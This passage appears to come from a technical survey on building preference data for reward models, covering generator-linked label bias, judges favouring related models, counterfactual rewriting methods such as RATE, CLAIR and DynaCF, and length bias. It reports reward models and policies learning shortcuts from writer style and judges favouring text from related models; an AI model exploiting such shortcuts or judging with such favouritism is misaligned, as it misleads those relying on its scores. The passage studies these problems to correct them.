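The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 finished responses but the worst at training the policy. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct even started from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training.

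Fein and colleagues think a preference for familiar style may explain part of this gap. A reward model that scores another model's style more highly could push the policy toward that style instead of toward better answers, though the experiment doesn't test this. A fixed bonus for Tulu-like text wouldn't be enough to do this, because reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward among the policy's own responses, and a bonus added to all of them cancels out. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

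### What mixed generators do to a policy

The damage is clearest in safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the responses came from. It then sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the reply the worst harmfulness score. The last column averages the six models.

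| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers' choice in the original dataset | Written by the model in training | 57 |
| Written by a larger model | Written by the model in training | 55 |
| Written by GPT-4o | Written by the model in training | 54 |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28 |
| Human labellers' choice in the original dataset | The response they rejected | 26 |
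| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22 |
| Best from the model in training | Worst from the model in training | 14 |

When one source wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, over half the replies were harmful. The two rows with human choices are the most informative because they use the same kind of chosen response. Replacing the response people had rejected with the model's own text more than doubled the harmful replies.

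Two other signs point to a shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones with almost no overlap.

The rows differ in how the pairs were labeled as well as in who wrote the responses, though. Nobody checked whether GPT-4o's response was safer than the one it replaced, whereas people or a reward model had compared the responses in the last four rows. Some of the damage may therefore come from wrong labels. The best result could also come either from using a single generator for both responses or from that generator being the model in training. Taking both responses from a third model would have separated these causes, but Wang and colleagues didn't try that.

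Ordinary style controls made no clear difference to how often one model gave harmful replies. The rate was 51% without them, 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after removing leftover formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 test requests, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Scores on general benchmarks were nearly the same for all the datasets, but these were mostly multiple-choice tests, where this amount of DPO training hardly changes scores.

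Labels that depend on which model wrote the response can still produce gains. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained models on pairs of answers to reasoning problems, with a 7B model's answer always chosen and a 3B model's always rejected. The gains were similar to those from pairs of correct and incorrect answers all generated by one model, DeepSeek-R1.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that preference training pushes a policy along the difference between the two responses, and can carry it past the quality of the chosen one. When the responses were meant to differ only in the number of sections with bold headings, DPO made a small Llama model write more sections. Training thus amplifies whatever differs between the responses. If a larger model's answers contain better reasoning, the policy learns both the better reasoning and the larger model's habits, which may be worthwhile.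 Such pairs are less useful for training a reward model, because it will have to distinguish good reasoning from bad in responses written by the same model.

### Judges that favour related models

A language model that labels pairs tends to favour its own text, so its labels can depend on which model wrote each response even when the two responses are equally good.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that this favouritism extends to models trained on the judge's text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other on two public sets of questions.

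Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The other student model showed the same pattern. All the clear cases involve Gemini, so the effect depends heavily on which judges are compared.

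For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score shrank as the link between judge and writer weakened:

| Link between judge and writer of the training data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Writer learned from the judge's text | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9 |
| Same company, different series | 2.8 |

It also fell to 5.2% when the large models supplied only the preference labels for DPO, not the responses. A student model seems to pick up a judge's preferences much more from text the judge wrote than from its labels.

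A judge model can favour responses from a related model without recognizing them. When asked which responses came from their own students, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students wrote a response 82.4% of the time, so the students had clearly inherited recognizable patterns.

The safest judge is therefore one from a model family that neither wrote any of the responses nor was used to train the models that did. Many developers don't disclose their training data, so a builder often can't confirm the second condition. Even an unrelated judge isn't guaranteed to be independent. Yang and colleagues report that on EmoPrefer, a judge that had never seen the dataset's labels still chose the description from the generator that usually won in 64% of the pairs where people had preferred the other description.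 This may be because people and language models prefer some of the same styles.

### Four ways to break the link

A builder can keep the writer from predicting the label in three ways, and can use a fourth design to test whether that worked.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | Variety it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator writes both responses in a pair | Any link between writer and label | Habits that change when that writer is wrong | Contrast between strong and weak writers |
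| Every generator wins as often as it loses | A fixed bonus for any writer | Bonuses that depend on the topic | Most pairs between unequal generators |
| One model paraphrases both responses | Much of the difference in tone and layout | Which points each writer makes, and in what order | Every voice except the paraphraser's |
| Test on a generator left out of training | Nothing, since it only detects the problem | Habits that the left-out model shares with others | One generator's training data |

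**One generator per pair.** The dataset as a whole can still use many generators, as long as each pair stays within one of them. This keeps most of the variety and makes the writer useless as a clue. The difficulty is finding enough contrast. If a generator answers a prompt correctly with probability p, eight attempts include at least one right and one wrong answer with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

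That probability is 99% when p is 0.5, but 34% when p is 0.95 and 8% when p is 0.99. Getting wrong responses from a strong generator therefore takes hard prompts or instructions to make mistakes, which can introduce their own patterns into the responses.

Malik and colleagues used this design for the precise-instruction part of their benchmark. They took all four responses to each prompt from one model so that differences in general quality would not obscure how well each response followed the instruction. For their factuality questions, where accuracy decided the label, they found no clear difference in difficulty between sets of responses from one model and sets from several. Mixing models probably does less harm when something other than a model's reputation determines the label.

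As with matched lengths, training on such pairs doesn't remove a reward model's existing preferences, so it can still favor responses from its own base model's family. This bias is harmless when ranking responses from one policy, but not when comparing two policies. A generator may also ramble or hedge more when it gives a wrong answer, so the builder still has to check length and tone.

Pairs from different generators can train the reward model to ignore which model wrote a response when each generator wins exactly half its pairs. If each generator g has a bonus b_g, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the bonuses predict each generator's actual number of wins. Bonuses of zero predict that every generator wins half its pairs, so they minimize the loss when the wins are balanced.

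Suppose generator A's responses always beat B's, B's always beat C's, and C's always beat A's, with the same number of pairs for each matchup. Each generator wins half its pairs, so a reward model that scores responses separately gains nothing from recognizing the generator. A model that compares both responses could still memorize which generator wins each matchup. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the winners within each pairing of generators, so that neither kind of model benefits from recognizing them. As with length, the balance also has to hold within each type of prompt.

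Balancing the pairs so that each generator wins equally often discards much less data when the generators are similar in strength. If one generator wins 95 of 100 pairs against another, balancing keeps only ten pairs, five won by each. The five that the weaker generator won may include many labelling mistakes, in which case discarding pairs based on these noisy labels overcorrects.

Paraphrasing a response changes who appears to have written it. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that text paraphrased by a language model moves toward that model's own style, so classifiers often attribute it to the paraphraser. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) found that classifiers had increasing trouble telling human research ideas from machine-generated ones after several rounds of paraphrasing. Both responses in a preference pair have to go through the same paraphraser, because rewriting only one would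 give the reward model a new stylistic clue.

The effect on judges is less certain. When Li and colleagues had a small model rewrite responses to neutralize their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Neutralizing only the wording lowered the scores less. But on pairs with human labels, paraphrasing didn't reduce GPT-4's bias toward models trained on its text, which went from 17.8 to 18.7 by their measure. A builder can check a paraphrased dataset by training a classifier to name the original generator. If the classifier still does much better than guessing, a reward model can also learn to tell the generators apart. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors, and it trains the reward model only on the paraphraser's prose.

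Holding out a generator can test whether a reward model relies on knowing who wrote a response, though none of these studies does quite this. The test compares two reward models trained on equal amounts of data, one with generator G's responses and one without, on the same test pairs. Some pairs should contain two responses by G, and others should set G against a generator that both models have seen. A reward model that relies on known writers will do worse on the second kind of pair when the familiar generator usually wins but G's response is better. The test needs both models because G's responses may simply be harder to judge.

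The held-out generator should come from a family absent from the training data. Li and colleagues found about three times as much leakage within a series as between different series from the same company, so holding out one Qwen model while training on other Qwen models would be a weak test. The reward model's base should also come from a different family than the held-out generator, since the base's bias toward its own family doesn't depend on the preference data.

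## Rewriting responses so that only one attribute changes

Matching and balancing can use only the responses already in a dataset. A language model can write responses the dataset lacks by changing one attribute of an existing response. Ideally, the original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair that differs only in that attribute. But rewrites nearly always change something else too, so the builder has to find the unwanted changes and keep them from predicting the preference label.

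### Asking for one change

The simplest prompt names the attribute to change and forbids any other change. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a response longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to answer it.

Other prompts specify what the rewrite must keep. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies how to combine the verdicts of AI judges, defines each kind of edit by the attribute and passage to change, the rule for changing it, and the constraints the result must meet. Its prompt for shortening Yelp reviews tells the model to remove only redundancy and filler and to keep every fact, number, name and claim.

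*RewardExplainer* first has a language model copy out the short passages that show the attribute. The rewriter then edits only those passages, unless the answer would stop making sense without further changes. The prompt also instructs the rewriter to preserve the response's errors. Correcting a sum while adding jargon, for example, would change the answer's correctness as well as its style.

Language models overstep these instructions partly because of general rewriting tendencies. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute Reber and colleagues had asked it to change. Models also add phrases they use often. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 added constructions like "X, not Y" when they revised their own drafts of research papers, while Haiku 4.5 did not. Revising a paper is a looser task than changing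 one attribute, but the result suggests that these tendencies differ between models.

Better prompting can't entirely stop a rewrite from changing more than the intended attribute, because an attribute has to be expressed in particular words. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes every text edit as a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with incidental changes in vocabulary and syntax.

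### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, measures how an attribute affects a reward model's scores even when the rewrites are imperfect. Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let R be the reward. Imagine two versions of each response, Y(1) and Y(0), that are identical except for the attribute. The average treatment effect is

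ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where X is the prompt and E means the average over prompts and responses. The data contain only one version of each response, so the difference has to be estimated.

The naive estimator is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of responses without it, so it has the same weakness as a raw correlation.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each response y with its own rewrite. Write Re(y, w) for the text that results from asking the rewriter to set the attribute to w. The estimated effect for one response is then

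- R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) if y lacks it.

Only one of the two texts has been through the rewriter, so the difference also includes corrected typos and any other side effects. RATE removes this asymmetry by rewriting the rewrite back to the original value of the attribute:

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y had the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacked it.

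The original response's score no longer appears. Averaging the first line gives the effect among responses that had the attribute, and averaging the second gives the effect among those that lacked it. The two effects can differ because adding detail to a thin answer may raise its score more than removing detail from a thorough answer lowers it. The ATE is the average of the two effects, weighted by group size.

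To show when this works, Reber and colleagues divide a response's properties into the attribute W, properties Z that the rewriter never touches (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it may change (such as typos). They make two assumptions:

1. The unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Each rewrite draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whether it adds the attribute or removes it.
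2. The unwanted changes add to the reward without interacting with anything else, so R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ) for a given prompt.

Let m be the average of B(ξ) over the rewriter's output. For a response that had the attribute, the twice-rewritten version has an expected score of A(1, Z) + m, and the once-rewritten version has A(0, Z) + m. Subtracting removes m and leaves the true effect, A(1, Z) − A(0, Z). If rewards are bounded and responses are sampled independently, the estimate is therefore right on average, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

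Comparing each response with a single rewrite can bias the estimate of an attribute's effect, because rewriting may also tidy the text. If tidying adds g points to the score, the estimate is too low by g for responses that originally had the attribute and too high by g for those that lacked it. These errors cancel on average if both groups are the same size and equally untidy, but not if untidiness is correlated with the attribute.

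### Reviews with typos

The experiment in which only film reviews beginning with a vowel received typos creates exactly that problem. The attribute is whether the review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect on the reward. Reber and colleagues print the scores of two reviews:

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
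| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Begins with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The first review opened with "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". In the first rewrite, GPT-4o dropped "It was" to change the first letter and also corrected the spelling. The second rewrite restored "It was" and kept the correct spelling, so the two rewrites differ only in the opening. In the second review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". This altered a fact, but the alteration is the same in both rewrites.

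As the share of misspelled words rose across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier's output, and this effect should also be about zero. The researchers varied how strongly length and sentiment were correlated in over 9,000 film reviews, up to a version in which every long review was positive and every short one negative. As the correlation grew, RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

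The true effect is unknown for real reward models, but the naive comparison gave much larger estimates than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT designed one of these models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. The RATE estimates suggest that it reduced length bias less than the naive comparison implies, and that it may have started to penalize complexity.

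Individual examples suggest why the estimated effect of length shrinks under RATE. Reber and colleagues list eight randomly chosen answers to questions from a Reddit forum, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. On average, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length for these eight is 0.019 and the RATE estimate is 0.002. One answer, about first-person shooter games, had no capital letters. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain probably came from tidying the text.

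The reward for another answer, about the website Digg, fell from 0.137 to 0.113 when the answer was shortened and to 0.110 when it was lengthened again. The lengthened version contained filler such as "quite a journey". A rewriter told to change only length will often add filler, so RATE's small estimates reflect how reward models respond to filler. They don't rule out a large effect when the extra words carry content.

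### When the errors don't cancel

The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes different mistakes in each direction. Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives half a point for headings, and the rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. Every RATE comparison is then between a longer text with headings and a shorter text without them. The estimated effect of length is half a point, although the true effect is zero, and further rewrites would repeat the error.

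When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of chatbot answers, the claims in one answer changed too. The answer listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. To make it negative, GPT-4o listed what the degree is "unable to" provide, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making it positive again brought the reward back to 0.109. The claims reversed along with the sentiment both times, but RATE attributes the whole difference to sentiment. Other texts have no clear value of the attribute to change. For example, the rewrite of a neutral question about folding clothes included the phrase "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases and avoid datasets in which they are common.

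The second assumption fails if the value of the attribute depends on something the rewriter changes. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | Without jargon | With jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Text with typos | 1 | 1 |
| Clean text | 3 | 4 |

Suppose adding jargon raises a response's score by one point if the response has no typos, and has no effect if it does. If half the original responses contain typos, the true average effect is 0.5. A rewriter that corrects every typo leaves only clean text to compare, so RATE reports an effect of 1, which is correct for clean text but twice the effect on the original data.

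### Building pairs from two rewrites

RATE is a measuring method, but a builder can use the same two texts as a preference pair:

1. Choose responses, half with the attribute and half without it.
2. Rewrite each one to the opposite value.
3. Rewrite the result back.
4. Set the original aside and pair the two rewrites.

Both responses in the pair now contain traces of the rewriter, but one has been rewritten twice, so its traces may be stronger. Starting with equal numbers of responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it prevents the number of rewrites from predicting the label. The procedure is cheap, since Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

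For training data, the first assumption matters most. If unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions, the better version will be more polished as often as it is less polished, so polish can't predict the label. Balancing achieves the same condition by discarding pairs. This condition holds only across many pairs, and in any single pair the better content can still have the clumsier wording.

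The second assumption affects how well what a reward model learns transfers to other text, since the model may respond differently to the attribute in writing that is rougher than the rewriter's.

### Contrastive revision

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR, an influential early method that rewrites only one response in each preference pair. The rejected response is an answer from the model being trained. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, minimally revises that answer to improve it, and the revision becomes the chosen response.

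They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs for the same 32,000 prompts, and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each set. Overlap is the number of distinct tokens the two responses share, as a percentage of all distinct tokens in either. The last two columns show the largest gain, in points, on a benchmark of hard questions at any of 18 checkpoints. APO-zero is a variant of DPO designed to raise the probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones, whereas DPO controls only the difference between the two.

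| Chosen response | Overlap with rejected response (%) | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the rejected one (CLAIR) | 43.1 | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Better of two answers from the model in training | 39.1 | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Better of two answers from other models | 18.1 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, written from scratch | 24.4 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

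The same models wrote each side of the pairs in the first and last rows, so the gap between those rows supports the case for small revisions. CLAIR did better than ordinary sampling with APO-zero but worse with DPO, so that comparison is less clear. Reporting the best checkpoint also makes every row look better. With APO-zero, CLAIR's gain averaged 2.93 points over all the checkpoints.

CLAIR did not isolate a single attribute, because it prompted the reviser to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. In one example, a user asked about a table in which three of five restaurants were in Paris. The original answer counted two. The revision corrected this to three, but also added a line about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Word overlap between original and revised answers was only four points higher than between two independent answers from one model, so the revisions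 were far from minimal. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest designing the reviser so that it doesn't increase length.

The recipe also has a drawback for reward models, because GPT-4 Turbo worked on every chosen response and no rejected one. The last row of the table shares this flaw, so the comparison can't show how much harm it does. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the benefit of contrast comes largely from the higher quality of the chosen responses.

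Later methods differ in which response they edit. *VaPR* (2025), a dataset for models that handle images and text, uses targeted edits to create rejected responses that are close to the chosen ones in style and length, even in answers of more than 100 tokens. *RewardExplainer* also rewrites only the rejected response, adding a suspected bias such as padding, so the rewriter's own writing patterns appear only in the rejected response.

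Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, uses a language model either to improve a weak answer on one attribute, such as factuality, or to worsen a good answer on it. The rewrite is labeled as preferred in the first case and rejected in the second. With equal numbers of both, the language model's writing habits no longer predict the label overall, though each pair still contains one rewritten text and one original. Crome then keeps mainly the pairs that are difficult for an ordinary reward model, which could upset this balance, so builders should count the preferred and rejected rewrites again after filtering. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other attributes may change along with the intended one.

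### Checking each pair

The first check is whether the target attribute changed. A program can do this for the number of words or list items, but a judge has to assess tone or factuality. *RewardExplainer* also checks that the chosen response is still better after the edit, since an added caveat or example may have improved the rejected response.

Simple rules can catch many other failures. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit chosen responses with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules remove headings, repeated sentences and stock phrases, so they don't introduce a rewriter's own vocabulary. An edited response has to pass these tests:

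| Test | Chat and safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not empty and not identical to the original | Required | Required | Required |
| Minimum token overlap with the original | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Every number kept | Not required | Required | Required |

The rules shorten a response only if it is substantially longer than the rejected one. If no edited version passes, the original pair keeps its full weight in training.

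During training, DynaCF measures how much each edit to a response changes the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and gives less weight to pairs whose gap changes a lot or reverses. With a 4B reward model, accuracy on RM-Bench pairs whose wrong answer has the richer style rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Using separate rules for mathematics and code, rather than applying the chat rules to everything, raised the overall score from 71.5% to 73.1%.

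Word overlap is a weak test of whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Deleting "not" from a 20-word sentence leaves 95% of the words, enough to pass even the mathematics threshold. Checking that every number still appears won't catch two numbers that have been swapped. High thresholds also reject extensive paraphrases that keep the meaning, so they suit small edits better than full rewrites.

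A language model usually judges whether a rewrite preserves meaning, and *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) shows how easily one can miss a change. Kaliutau altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "some" to "all" or from "roughly" to "exactly". Gemma 4 31B then reworded everything around the altered sentence. Four models judged whether each version preserved the original meaning, first with a plain instruction and then with a short checklist covering qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causal claims. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved.

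| Judge | Altered word only | Altered word inside a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only change, but approved the same change within a rewrite, calling it "minor".

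A checklist is clearly worth adding, but it's uncertain how much it helps. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 had possible shifts in meaning besides the planted one, so judges using the checklist may have rejected some passages for those shifts instead. The study also didn't measure how often judges using the checklist reject faithful paraphrases.

The review of 24 rewrites also shows that builders can't rely on the prompt, which required Gemma to keep every claim and qualification. The prompt also required a length within 15% of the original, but 16 of the 80 rewrites missed that range. A program should enforce the length limit, unless length is the target attribute, in which case the number of claims has to stay fixed instead.

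Human spot checks remain necessary. *VaPR* had three people review each of 500 samples drawn from ten types of task. Even if 100 randomly chosen pairs contain no unwanted changes, the true rate could still be about 3%. The builder should sample rewrites that add the attribute separately from those that remove it, because errors can predict the label if their rates differ between the two groups.

### Checking the whole set

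Pairs that pass individually can still share a pattern. One way to look for it is to compare the edit with a placebo. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It did so 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead, so the gender swap may have had no effect beyond that of rewording.

One recommended check is to compare a targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text. When an earlier medical study was reanalyzed this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method can detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a task that matches biographies to occupations. A builder can apply it by scoring each original response, its targeted rewrite, and a paraphrase that changes as much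 text as the rewrite. If padding changes the reward no more than paraphrasing does, the change is poor evidence that the model rewards padding.

Rewriting a response and then rewriting it back is another way to check that only the target attribute changed. If nothing else changed, the scores should return to their original distribution. When Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment, the distribution had shifted, which revealed unwanted changes without anyone having to specify what they were.

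*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and another that avoided them. The paper reports several tests of the whole set of pairs. The answers are not rewrites of each other, but the same tests work on rewritten pairs.

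The two answers in a pair shared a fair amount of vocabulary, scoring about 0.4 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1. The chosen answers overlapped with the user's criteria 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the rejected ones, which suggests that the intended attribute changed.

One style-only classifier saw just the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another saw five measures such as length and punctuation. They were right 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the answers, but 65% is well above chance, and several of the reward models they tested did no better on questions about art and entertainment. As on EmoPrefer, the reward models' scores don't show whether they used style.

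A different model, Qwen 2.5 32B, paraphrased every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so their choices didn't depend much on exact wording. But paraphrasing may preserve length and level of detail, which a reward model could still use. Running the style classifiers again on the paraphrased answers would help test for this.

Human raters scored the chosen answers about 3.4 points higher than the rejected ones on the user's criteria, using a five-point scale. This difference was intended, but the chosen answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, which were supposed to stay equal. A reward model given no information about the user could still gain accuracy from these smaller, unintended differences.

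## Training on rewritten pairs and choosing their labels

After creating two versions of a response that differ in a single attribute, the builder has to decide how to label them. For example, if one version is a padded copy that makes the same claims as the original, labeling it as worse trains the reward model to penalize length, while labeling the two as equal trains it to ignore length.

### One pair, several possible labels

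A label can be any number q from 0 to 1, giving the probability that the styled version is better. Write Δ for the styled version's score minus the plain version's. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest at Δ = ln(q / (1 − q)).

A tie label sets q to 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If the styled version starts two points ahead, training narrows the gap until it reaches zero. Marking the styled version as worse sets q to 0, and the loss then has no minimum: it keeps falling as the styled version's score drops further below the other's. Training keeps pushing the scores apart until other data counteracts the label or training ends. If the training software accepts only pairs with a winner, including a pair twice with opposite labels has the same effect as a tie.

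Human votes can supply values of q between those for a tie and a plain "worse" label. In the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the wordier version 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. Using those shares as q would set target penalties of 0.68 points for wordiness and 1.33 for jargon. A tie label for jargon would penalize it too little, and a plain "worse" label would penalize it too much.

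When the two responses in a pair differ in substance but share the same style, style cancels out of the difference between their scores. Such pairs train the reward model to be sensitive to substance but, like matched pairs, leave any existing style preference in place. Removing that preference also requires pairs in which style varies.

| What differs between the versions | Label | What the reward model learns |
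|---|---|---|
| Style only | Tie | Indifference to the style |
| Style only | Share of people choosing each version | A preference about as strong as people's |
| Style only | Styled version is worse | A penalty with no set limit |
| Substance only | Better substance wins | Sensitivity to substance |
| Both, with the style on the worse version | Better substance wins | Sensitivity to substance, a penalty on the style, or both |

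### Adding the feature to the response that already lost

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the arrangement in the last row to correct the biases they had measured. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They left the chosen response unchanged and labeled it as better than the new version. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

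Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models had not favoured lists or agreeable answers more than people did, but the recipe penalised both anyway. A builder can avoid this by first comparing how often the reward model and people prefer each feature, then making penalty pairs only for features the model favours more than people do.

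The recipe also always adds the feature to the worse answer. In the toy model with weight a on quality and weight b on style, the chosen response in an original pair is better and more styled, so it leads by a + b. In a new pair, it is better but less styled, so it leads by a − b. Suppose the original labels contain enough mistakes to keep a + b at 2. The new labels contain none, so training keeps raising a − b. When a − b reaches 4, a is 3 and b is −1, so the reward model penalizes the style in good answers too.

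The drop in disagreement doesn't rule this out, because a reward model that rejected every version with added jargon would disagree with people in only about 20.9% of the jargon pairs. It would still fail whenever a specialist needs the technical terms.

It would help to have GPT-4o add the feature to the chosen response instead in an equal number of pairs. That response would still count as better than the plain rejected one. The feature and GPT-4o's habits as a rewriter would then appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses. The builder would have to check that the addition hasn't made the chosen response worse than the rejected one, which is a real risk when the two are close in quality.

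### Relabelling pairs that flip when the length changes

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, combined pairs that hold content fixed with pairs that hold length fixed. They sorted responses into five length bins and treated responses in the same bin as equally long. The bins are coarse, since the top one runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens. Their procedure has five steps:

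1. Take a pair in which the preferred response, A, is longer than B and falls in a different bin.
2. Have GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses in two ways. One set of rewrites keeps the content and changes the length, for example by adding filler such as "We are currently in the present moment". The other set keeps the length and changes the content.
3. Have a reference reward model compare A and B again, using the versions with changed lengths. If more than half of these comparisons reverse its original choice, flag the pair as driven by length.
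4. For a flagged pair, take A′, a version of A with the same content at B's length, and label B as better than A′.
5. Take A″, a version of A with altered content at the same length, and label A as better than A″.

The procedure flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.4%. Kim and colleagues tested only pairs in which the longer response had won, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset. About a third of the 699,000 original pairs met their conditions.

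The labels in both kinds of pair are questionable. B is labeled better than A′ because the reference model chose it when the two texts were of similar length, and nobody checked whether B has the better content. If GPT-4o mini dropped a useful point while shortening A, B may be better than A′ but not better than A.

The rule for A″ assumes that changing a reply's content makes it worse. In one example, a reply about a singer's career does get worse when "fourth studio album" is changed to "fifth". But the rule also marks another rewrite of that reply as worse, even though it adds two of the singer's hit songs and correctly names their albums.

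A reward model may also learn to predict the label by recognizing GPT-4o mini's prose. A″ is always a rewrite and always loses to an original, and so does A′ when it is paired with B. Kim and colleagues also count reversals caused by changing B's length. Pairs built from those could include winning rewrites, but the rewrite would still lose in all 213,699 altered-content pairs.

They then trained 3B reward models on the new pairs and used each to train a policy. The table compares the original reward model, its retrained version and ODIN, a design that gives length a separate output and discards that output. The second column uses Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. The win rates are against Llama 2 7B Chat, and the length-controlled rate estimates the win rate if both models' answers were equally long.

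| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | Accuracy when the shorter response won (%) | Policy's win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Policy's answer length (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6 | 24.9 | 28.45 | 18.97 | 100 |
| Retrained | 50.6 | 49.3 | 32.55 | 37.18 | 55 |
| ODIN | 49.6 | 46.3 | 11.34 | 12.19 | 50 |

Retraining doubled accuracy on the pairs won by shorter responses, but only to 49.3%, about the same as random guessing. On RewardBench, the retrained model scored within three points of 50% in all four categories, and its accuracy in ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The retraining removed the preference for length but left the model with little ability to judge content.

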